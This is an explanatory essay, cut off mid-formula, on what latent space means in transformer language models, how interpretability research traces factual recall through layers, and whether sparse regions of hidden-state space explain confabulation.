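# Latent Space in Language Models and Whether Its Sparse Regions Cause Confabulation

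## What is latent space in a language model, and what is confabulation?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Inside the model, text is represented as long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a *latent space*, so people often describe the model's workings as movement through this space. Language models also produce false statements that read just like true ones, such as references to legal precedents or papers that don't exist. When a model lacks a fact and produces an invented answer instead, that answer is called a *confabulation*.

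A popular explanation of confabulation, the sparse-region explanation, is that some questions lead the model into parts of latent space that its training text barely covered, where it produces something plausible anyway. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what kind of space latent space is, because several properties that people associate with the word "space" come from a different family of AI models.

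### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a *token embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token when it enters the model. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. For example, "dog" and "cat" acquire similar embeddings because both fit in a great many of the same sentences, such as one about hiring a pet sitter to feed an animal, where "chair" would not fit.

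As a toy example of similarity, suppose the token "dog" has the invented vector (4, 1), "cat" has (3, 1) and "chair" has (0, 2). A common measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, we multiply two vectors number by number, add the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

$$\cos(\text{dog},\text{cat})=\frac{4\cdot 3+1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{17}\cdot\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.997 \qquad \cos(\text{dog},\text{chair})=\frac{4\cdot 0+1\cdot 2}{\sqrt{17}\cdot 2}\approx 0.24$$

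A token has the same embedding in every sentence. Context comes in afterwards, as the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how this works in the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP part (a small neural network, short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it starts from. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is

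$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the token embedding. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. The word "bank" starts from the same embedding in "the river bank" and "she robbed the bank", but by the middle layers its hidden states in the two sentences differ, because attention has brought in something from the words before it.

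The last step is the *readout*. It takes the final hidden state at the last position and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the final hidden state for the pet-sitter sentence is (1, 2), and the readout has the vectors (1, 1) for "dog", (2, 0) for "cat" and (2, −1) for "chair". Multiplying and adding as before gives logits of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives

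$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2+e^0}\approx 0.705,\qquad \frac{e^2}{e^3+e^2+e^0}\approx 0.259,\qquad \frac{e^0}{e^3+e^2+e^0}\approx 0.035$$

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the program always draws a token, even if that token begins the sentence "I don't know".

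### Where the term comes from, and what it brings with it

The term "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is one that is not observed directly but affects what is observed. Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is latent space?*, gives the example of a bridge with a sensor that weighs passing vehicles. The sensor doesn't record whether a vehicle is a convertible or a truck, but the type of vehicle strongly affects its weight, so an analyst can infer the types from patterns in the weights.

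Machine learning adopted the idea through the *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Bergmann's example uses images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and so 784 numbers, most of which describe empty background. An autoencoder reduces each image to far fewer numbers in a narrow middle layer, then reconstructs the image from those alone. To do this well, the network has to keep what matters about the digit and drop the rest. Strictly speaking, the latent space is the space of values that this middle layer can take.

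A later variety, the variational autoencoder, generates new images as well as compressing old ones. For this, its designers want two properties that Bergmann calls continuity (nearby points decode to similar content) and completeness (any sampled point decodes to something meaningful). They therefore add a term to the training objective that pulls the codes towards a distribution chosen in advance, called the *prior*, which is usually the bell-shaped normal distribution. The designer can then pick a random point and expect a sensible picture, though real autoencoders achieve this imperfectly.

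Language models inherited the term "latent space" from models that were designed to have one. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines a language model's latent space as a "family of hidden-state spaces". According to the survey, the objective of rebuilding the input shapes an image generator's latent space, whereas next-token prediction organises a language model's hidden states without explicitly constraining their geometry. Any layout they have is therefore a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

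GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to Elhage and colleagues. Including the token embeddings, that makes 97 successive spaces, each with 12,288 dimensions. A ten-token question has a hidden state at each of its ten positions in each space, which gives 970 points, or about 11.9 million numbers. The question's location in latent space is therefore defined only for a given layer and position. The vectors have the same length from the embedding to the readout, so there is no narrow middle layer.

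Individual dimensions of the residual stream do not mean much on their own, unlike those of the latent space Bergmann describes, where each dimension corresponds to a latent variable. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The axes are therefore arbitrary, and the information is in how hidden states relate to each other and to the weights that act on them.

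Popular accounts tend to conflate these ideas. Kelly's *Latent Space as a New Medium* describes a single map of everything in billions of dimensions, where a question starts as a direction that points to its answer and "white spaces" lie between the known things. Kelly's figure of billions is the number of parameters in the model, the weights that stay fixed after training. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions and exists only while the model is processing a particular text. The idea of white spaces comes from models with a prior. Nobody has specified which points in a language model's spaces should be meaningful, so an empty region might be a gap in the model's knowledge or just a combination of numbers that no text ever produces.

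Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, warns that talk of latent space risks turning into a "folk theory". She lists four common assumptions: that every point decodes to something sensible, that small moves in the space make small changes in the output, that distance matches perceived similarity, and that the point determines the output. Compact autoencoders come close to meeting all four, but none of the candidate spaces she checked in diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, did. For instance, any sample of the random noise that a picture starts from yields a proper image, but the layout of the noise space is unrelated to visual similarity. These assumptions make the sparse-region explanation of confabulation sound natural, but her experiments cover only images, so each assumption still needs evidence in language models.

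### Confabulation and hallucination

*Hallucination* is the general word for false or unsupported output from a language model, whatever the cause. *Confabulation* comes from psychiatry, where a patient with amnesia, asked about an event they attended, may invent a plausible story instead of admitting they do not remember. Beren (2023), in *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, prefers this term because of its psychiatric meaning.

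The most precise definition of confabulation in use comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define a confabulation as a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed used to draw tokens. For example, when asked with identical instructions about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception, falsehoods that it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors can look the same as confabulations to a user, but they have different mechanisms, and Farquhar and colleagues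 think that grouping them together is unhelpful.

The definition leads directly to a measurement, *semantic entropy*. Farquhar and colleagues draw several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments. They then group the answers by meaning: two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, which another language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The probability of a meaning $c$ for a question $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it, and the semantic entropy is

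$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group as $P(c\mid x)$. If seven of ten answers to the sotorasib question have one meaning and three have another, the entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 0.61$. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and about 1.61 if they are spread evenly over five meanings.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed from the token sequences alone, ignoring meaning. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this result that confabulations are a principal category of error. That is reasonable for their set-up, but the figures are a poor guide to how common confabulation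 is in everyday use. The researchers withheld the context passages that accompany some of the questions, partly to induce confabulation, and the models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters) are old.

Other authors define confabulation differently. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, use the word for fabricating facts about unknown entities, whether or not the answers vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for cases where the model answers without sufficient knowledge, so its answers disagree across samples. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, uses it for inventing content foreign to the topic, as opposed to ignoring a document the user supplied or getting a detail wrong while staying on topic. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*,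 use it as a synonym for hallucination.

The sparse-region explanation is about missing knowledge, so it needs the causal definition, under which a confabulation is a fluent, specific and false answer that the model invents because it lacks the fact. Variation between samples is then good evidence of confabulation but not part of the definition. A model that lacks an obscure politician's birth year might produce a different year in each sample or the same stereotyped guess every time. Both are confabulations by the causal definition, but semantic entropy would flag only the answers that vary.

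### Three things "confident" can mean

People usually complain that language models are *confidently* wrong, and the word covers at least three separate facts about an answer.

One is tone, which a model can pick up from encyclopedias whether or not it has learned the fact. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat for the function of STARD10, a lipid transfer protein. One answer was that it inhibits the mTOR pathway. When they resampled the model, the answers were that it regulates the cell's skeleton, genetic recombination, and fat metabolism. All four answers sound as sure as a textbook.

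Another is token probability, the softmax output. It measures how strongly the model favours one continuation over the alternatives, which may differ only in wording. When a model was asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, it gave the same answer in several phrasings, and the entropy over token sequences wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation. Token probability can also miss a confabulation. In an invented biography, nearly every word may have a high probability while the one token that carries the birth year has a probability of about one half, and averaging over the sentence would hide that uncertainty.

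The third is agreement, where the model's answer has the same meaning in every sample. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping answers by meaning, so its accuracy depends on the grouping. When some answers dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method counted them as different meanings and measured uncertainty where there was none.

Ordinary descriptions confuse the three senses of confidence. *LLMs and hallucination like white on rice* reproduces Wikipedia's definition of a hallucination as a "confident response" that the training data do not seem to justify. The definition's example is a chatbot with no knowledge of Tesla's revenue that picks a figure such as $13.6 billion and then keeps insisting on it. Insistence within one conversation is little evidence of agreement, because the figure is by then part of the text that the model is continuing.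 Testing for agreement would require asking again in a new conversation. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a confabulation cannot be confident in the sense of agreement, because its answers must vary. Any explanation of confident confabulation therefore needs to specify which sense of confidence is meant.

### The sparse-region explanation

*Latent Space as Idea Space*, a chapter of an online book about using AI for creative thinking, gives the clearest popular account of how sparse regions could cause confabulation. It attributes both hallucination and creativity to the model's path through latent space ending in "regions where its training data is sparse", where the output follows whatever statistical patterns are there. In its account, a model that invents an academic paper has moved to a place where such a paper would plausibly exist. Graham King, a blogger, similarly describes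 hallucinations as "simply points in the latent space that weren't in the training data".

A writer named Alioto gives a more technical version, summarised in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. He or she argues that a model hallucinates when its residual stream drifts into low-density or poorly reinforced regions, because it must still produce a token. *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, supports this with the observation that false citations follow the conventions of their field and cluster by topic. It concludes that models interpolate where training data are dense and extrapolate where they are sparse.

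These versions put the gap in different places. For Alioto it is among the hidden states. In the forum post it is in the training data, and the book chapter has sparse *data* and *regions* of latent space in the same phrase, as if a shortage of one were the same thing as emptiness in the other. They are different quantities. *Data sparsity* means that a fact or subject appears rarely or never in the training text. *Representation density* means how many hidden states, from some reference set of texts, lie near a given hidden state. Written out in full, the explanation has four links:

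1. The subject of the question was rare or absent in the training text.
2. Because of that, the hidden states that the question produces lie in a low-density region.
3. The model answers anyway, instead of saying that it does not know.
4. The answer is false, and the model gives it with confidence.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and each needs a different kind of test. Measuring rarity means counting mentions in a training corpus, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Measuring density requires access to the hidden states, a choice of layer and position, and a distance measure. A model's outputs show whether it abstains and whether its answers are true, but a test of confidence has to specify in advance which of the three senses it uses. The claim that a region is sparse because its subject is rare also needs its own evidence. An invented surname has never appeared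 in any training text, yet it consists of ordinary tokens in an ordinary sentence, and its hidden states could well lie close to those of many other surnames. A strangely phrased question about a famous person might produce hidden states far from any others.

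## How does a question become an answer inside the model?

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" has one correct continuation, "Apple". To produce it, a model has to combine two parts of the prompt, the company's name and the relation "is owned by", which are at different token positions. Researchers can now follow much of this process layer by layer. Most of their experiments use short prompts, fairly small models and questions that the model answers correctly, so we know less about how recall fails.

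### The path of a hidden state

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so we can draw the hidden states at one position as a path with one step per layer. In the toy pet-sitter sentence, the final hidden state was (1, 2). Let's say the model has two layers and the embedding of the last token is (1, −1). In the first layer, attention adds (1, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 1), which gives (2, 1). In the second, attention adds (−1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 1), so the path ends at (1, 2).

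The final hidden state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. If we ignore a rescaling step before the readout, each token's score is also a sum. The readout vector for "dog" was (1, 1), so the embedding contributes 0 to the score of "dog", the two parts of the first layer contribute 2 and 1, and the two parts of the second contribute −1 and 1. The total is 3, the same logit as before. We can describe this arithmetic as a journey or as a tally of votes. The tally is often the better description when several parts of the model independently raise the score of the same answer.

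Every token position has its own path. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, but the model predicts the next token only from the path at the last position.

### Reading the states along the way

The *logit lens* applies the readout to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) did this with GPT-2. In the toy example, the embedding (1, −1) gives "dog", "cat" and "chair" scores of 0, 2 and 3. The state after the first layer gives them 3, 4 and 3, and the last state gives them 3, 2 and 0. The lens would therefore show the top guess changing from "chair" to "cat" to "dog".

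GPT-2 behaved similarly. The guesses from its early layers were often nonsense or only the right part of speech, and a reasonable guess usually formed somewhere in the middle layers. After "an aut", the model's early guess was "oreceptor", which it later replaced with the correct "oregressive". One exception was a text that called for repeating the word "plasma". The lens showed the right answer only in the very last layers, even though the word was already in the prompt. According to the post, the lens reveals only some of what is going on.

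The logit lens can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it systematically favours certain words compared with the model's real output. The paper measures this bias in bits, where 0 means that the lens and the final layer give each word the same probability on average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

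These failures happen partly because different layers can represent the same thing differently. A direction that favours "dog" at the last layer may have another role at layer 10. Belrose and colleagues' *tuned lens* corrects for this by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and applying the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens's output match the model's final output as closely as possible.

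With the tuned lens, we can test whether wrong answers form differently from right ones. When a model lacks the answer, its guesses might settle in later layers. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested this in five models and found only weak correlations between wrong answers and later settling. Of these correlations, 97% were positive, but about 80% were below 0.3. Wrong answers do seem to settle slightly later, but the difference is too small to identify individual errors.

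### Three stages of recalling a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. In the "Beats Music" example, the account has three stages:

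1. **Enrichment.** At the last token of the subject, "Music", the early layers add many facts associated with the company.
2. **Relation transfer.** Attention carries what the prompt asks, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** Attention at the last position picks out the relevant attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject.

For the first stage, Geva and colleagues used the readout to list the 50 top-scoring tokens for a subject's hidden state, then checked what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. By the upper layers, the share was close to 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off the early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Most of the added facts must therefore have come from the MLPs' weights.

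To find the order of the other two stages, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

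The evidence for extraction is less clear-cut. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention output at the last position ranked the eventual answer above every other token. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention did more than copy a finished answer. MLPs also produced the answer in 31.3% of prompts. The three stages describe a common pattern, but many facts reach the output in some other way.

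### What later work confirmed and revised

The order has held up well. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested it in four newer models by transplanting hidden states between prompts. One prompt asked for the capital of France and another for the language of Japan. Agarwal replaced the hidden state at the last position of the France prompt with the one from the Japan prompt. In the middle layers, this often made the model answer "French", because the transplanted state carried the relation "language of" and the model applied it to France. In the late layers, the same transplant made the model answer "Japanese".

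The relation began to control the last position 10 to 16 layers before the country did. Information about the country was in the model from the start, but it took longer to reach the last position, which produces the answer. In the early layers, transplanting the hidden state at the country's own position changed the answer in 90 to 100% of trials, while transplanting the last position's state changed it in only about 2.4%. Agarwal used fill-in-the-blank prompts and models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact layers won't carry over to other models.

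*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) complicates the idea that a fact has one location. The researchers tested which layers must process "Angela Merkel" for a model to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They let only a few selected layers process Merkel's hidden state and filled in the skipped layers from a run on Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. In their illustration, the search jumps from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

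In both models tested, most facts needed several layers but not a continuous run of them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was sufficient by itself. These alternatives were longer and deeper than the sets the models use in normal runs, so they look like backups.

The components involved also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models hold factual associations more in attention. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, cite further studies in which several mechanisms each add support for the answer, rather than working in sequence. Geva and colleagues' stages remain a useful outline, but not all facts are recalled that way.

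### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

Some questions require a model to recall two facts in sequence. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model must get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin, unless it has memorised the combination. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this prompt. They built a replacement for the model's MLPs from 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which others.

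Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". In the trace, the Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

The trace describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. In the most direct test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Later layers therefore used the Texas features to arrive at the answer.

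This is good evidence for one prompt, but the researchers chose that prompt because their method worked on it. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even when it succeeds, it captures only a small part of what the model does.

Two-step questions also show why the order of layers matters. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that a model may have stored both facts and still fail. Early layers work out the intermediate entity, and later layers use it to find the answer. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. When Biran and colleagues fed hidden states from late layers back into earlier ones, the model often produced the right answer. *Back Attention* (2025) partly supports this account. In the failed cases it reports, information about the intermediate entity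 became available only around layer 28, with just a few layers left to use it, and the model tended to answer with that entity.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests another reason for such failures. In training, the model learns to represent "Texas" as an answer to one question, and that representation may not work as input to the next. This is a hypothesis, but either problem could produce a wrong answer even if the training data had no gaps.

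### A small set of unspoken words

The Dallas experiment did not show how common such intermediate steps are. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for them more systematically in newer Claude models. They wanted to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and then applied the readout:

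$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ contains the readout vectors and "norm" is the rescaling step. If $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged, we get the logit lens. The tuned lens was less useful for this purpose because it is trained to predict the final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps put the expected new answer first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order through the layers.

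These components form what Gurnee and colleagues call a *global workspace*, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They found workspace-like content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. At any one time it involved around 25 token directions, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The researchers also built separate representations of the intermediate concepts and split each into a part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part.

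Removing the workspace content produced behavior that looks a lot like confabulation. The model stayed fluent and still did well on multiple-choice questions, but heavy removal brought its accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. When continuing ordinary text, it often wrote something plausible that reflected general patterns instead of the specific context. This was an artificial intervention on a model that had the information, but it shows that a model can keep writing fluently after the content needed for a correct answer is removed.

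Gurnee and colleagues also created inputs that lie between known concepts by replacing a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state's position between the two countries roughly matched the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other, as measured along the line between them. The layers can therefore push an input that lies between two known concepts towards one of them, producing an answer that looks like any other.

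The J-lens covers only concepts that have a single token, and the researchers can't rule out that the early layers contain similar content that it misses. In a test with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, ordinary swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials and did badly on numbers. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to an open model and reproduces a small example, but the main results come from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models.

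### From one token to the next

Everything so far happens while the model produces a single token. A longer answer adds a second kind of movement, because each token that the program draws becomes part of the input for the next pass. The probability of a whole answer $t_1,\dots,t_n$ to a question $q$ is a product of the separate steps:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

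Suppose a user asks where an obscure politician was born. The model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.3, and the program draws it. Given "Leeds", the next place name, "England", might have a probability of 0.98, although the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.29. If the program had drawn "Cork", the model would have given "Ireland" a similarly high probability. Later sentences may add a school in Leeds and a career in Yorkshire, which fit the birthplace even though it was a guess.

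After the model outputs "Leeds", the token re-enters as the same vector whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.99, so neither the text nor the token's embedding shows how uncertain the answer was. Information about the uncertainty may still survive inside the model, because later positions can use attention to reach the hidden states of the question, and Lindsey and colleagues report circuits that track what information the model has.

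Writing a word down also gives early layers access to something that late layers worked out. Within one pass, information can't travel from layer 30 back to layer 5. But once the model has written "Texas", the next pass starts with that word in the text and can use all the layers for the second step. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, removing the workspace affected performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered the same problems directly.

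Models sometimes choose words well before writing them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and changing those features changed the ending. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so a word that appears late in an answer may have influenced the words before it. These experiments don't show whether models plan invented facts in the same way.

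A made-up detail early in an answer gives later words something to be consistent with, but a correct first token doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied failures in which the right answer can often be decoded from the middle layers but isn't selected. Editing the final hidden state made most of their models begin with the correct token in the majority of these failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

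### How far the travel metaphor holds

The idea of a question travelling through latent space is partly accurate, because hidden states change step by step, and researchers can alter an intermediate state and predict how the answer will change. But when a question "passes through Texas", Texas is only one of many components in the hidden state at that moment, so the whole state hasn't moved to a place called Texas. The Jacobian-lens results suggest that the part that matters most may be small.

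The readout scores every token in the vocabulary at once. No part of the model searches through stored answers. Attention is the closest thing to a lookup, but it compares positions in the current text.

While the model runs, it has only its weights and the text in its context. It doesn't store the hidden states that its training text produced, so it can't check whether the current one is close to any of them. A region's sparsity can therefore affect the answer only through what the trained weights do with vectors from that region. To show that sparse regions cause confabulation, researchers need to explain that effect as well as measure how sparse the regions are.

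A question also follows more than one route through the model. The attention and MLP parts act at every position, and information reaches the last position from several earlier positions. Hochman and colleagues found more than one sufficient set of layers even for a single fact.

The length of a path is also hard to measure. nostalgebraist first described GPT-2's guesses as jumping away from the input and then moving smoothly towards the output. This description relied on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Later in the post, nostalgebraist calls the description misleading because KL divergence is not a distance. Its value can change if we swap the two distributions, and a detour through a third distribution can be shorter than the direct route.

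Pictures of these paths lose even more. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo reduce hidden states from GPT-2 and LLaMA models to few enough dimensions to plot, and find that the outputs of attention and MLPs are clearly separated. Plots like these can reveal large patterns, but they can't preserve most distances. For example, up to 1,601 points can all be the same distance from one another in the 1,600 dimensions of the largest GPT-2, but only three can on a flat page.

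Two-dimensional plots of latent space often show the directions in which the hidden states vary most, which are not necessarily the ones that determine the answer. Belrose and colleagues found that two unusual dimensions dominated the variation in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onwards. In Claude, the workspace content that redirected answers made up less than a tenth of the variation. A blank area on a plot is therefore weak evidence of an empty region in latent space, and two dots that touch may represent hidden states that are far apart.

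## What would make a region sparse, and can that be measured?

To test the sparse-region explanation, researchers need to tell whether a given hidden state is in a sparse region. This is hard, partly because "sparse" has several meanings and partly because nearly all of a space with thousands of dimensions is empty.

### What "sparse" can mean

The simplest meaning is data sparsity, where the training text contains little about a subject. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), calls the resulting uncertainty *epistemic*, meaning that more data could reduce it. Its example is a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little text online.

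A region can also be sparse because few hidden states from a reference set lie near it, which is low representation density. *Where New Words Are Born* (2020), a study of how languages gain vocabulary, uses a similar definition for word vectors, counting how many others are within a fixed distance of a given one.

Where training data is sparse, representations can be sparse too. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each word embedding in BERT, an older language model, to its three nearest neighbours. The average was 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for words outside the top 5,000. Li and colleagues suggest that "holes" form around the rare words, where meaning is poorly defined.

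But the link isn't inevitable. *FRAGE* (2018) found that rare and common words occupied different parts of the embedding space, and that the nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular". It then changed the training method so that the rare words, though just as rare, were mixed in with common ones. Both experiments also used embeddings of single words, so they don't show where the hidden states of a whole question will be.

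Finally, a region can be empty because no input can produce a hidden state there. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they reach only scattered points and leave the space between them empty. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves under fairly general assumptions that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts gave the same state. Building on this result, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states during a run, almost surely gives a state that no prompt can produce.

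The proof rules out only an exact match, so a hole may be right next to a real hidden state. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three models and found none that came close, but no search can cover every prompt.

The model's design makes some regions unreachable. Just before the readout, a normalisation step gives every vector almost exactly the same length. As Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, the vectors therefore lie on the surface of a sphere, which a learned scaling then stretches into an ellipsoid. The point halfway between two of these vectors is inside the ellipsoid, where no input can produce a vector.

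A question is a prompt, so it can't lead the model to an unreachable point. The sparse-region explanation must therefore be about low representation density caused by data sparsity. The "sparse" in *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for studying language models, has an unrelated meaning. These tools rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, so even a hidden state in a very crowded region can have a sparse description.

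### Measuring distance and density

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a hidden state is from the centre of a reference set, taking into account how widely the set spreads in each direction. In the squared form that Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) use in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, it is

$$D^2(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

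where $\mu$ is the average of the reference states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together.

Suppose the reference states are centred on (0, 0) and have uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4=1$ and $2^2/0.25=16$. The first point is therefore an unremarkable one standard deviation from the centre, while the second is four away.

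Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as a single cloud, which can make a sparse region look dense. If half of the reference states are near −3 on a line and half are near 3, their average is 0. A hidden state at 0 then has a distance of zero, even though no reference states are near it.

The *distance to the k-th nearest neighbour*, $r_k(h)$, avoids this problem. We find the $k$ reference states closest to $h$ and record how far away the last of them is. In the example with two clusters, the state at 0 has no neighbour closer than about 3, so it looks isolated. To turn the distance into a density, we divide the share of reference states inside the ball of radius $r_k$ by the ball's volume:

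$$\hat p(h)=\frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k(h)^d}$$

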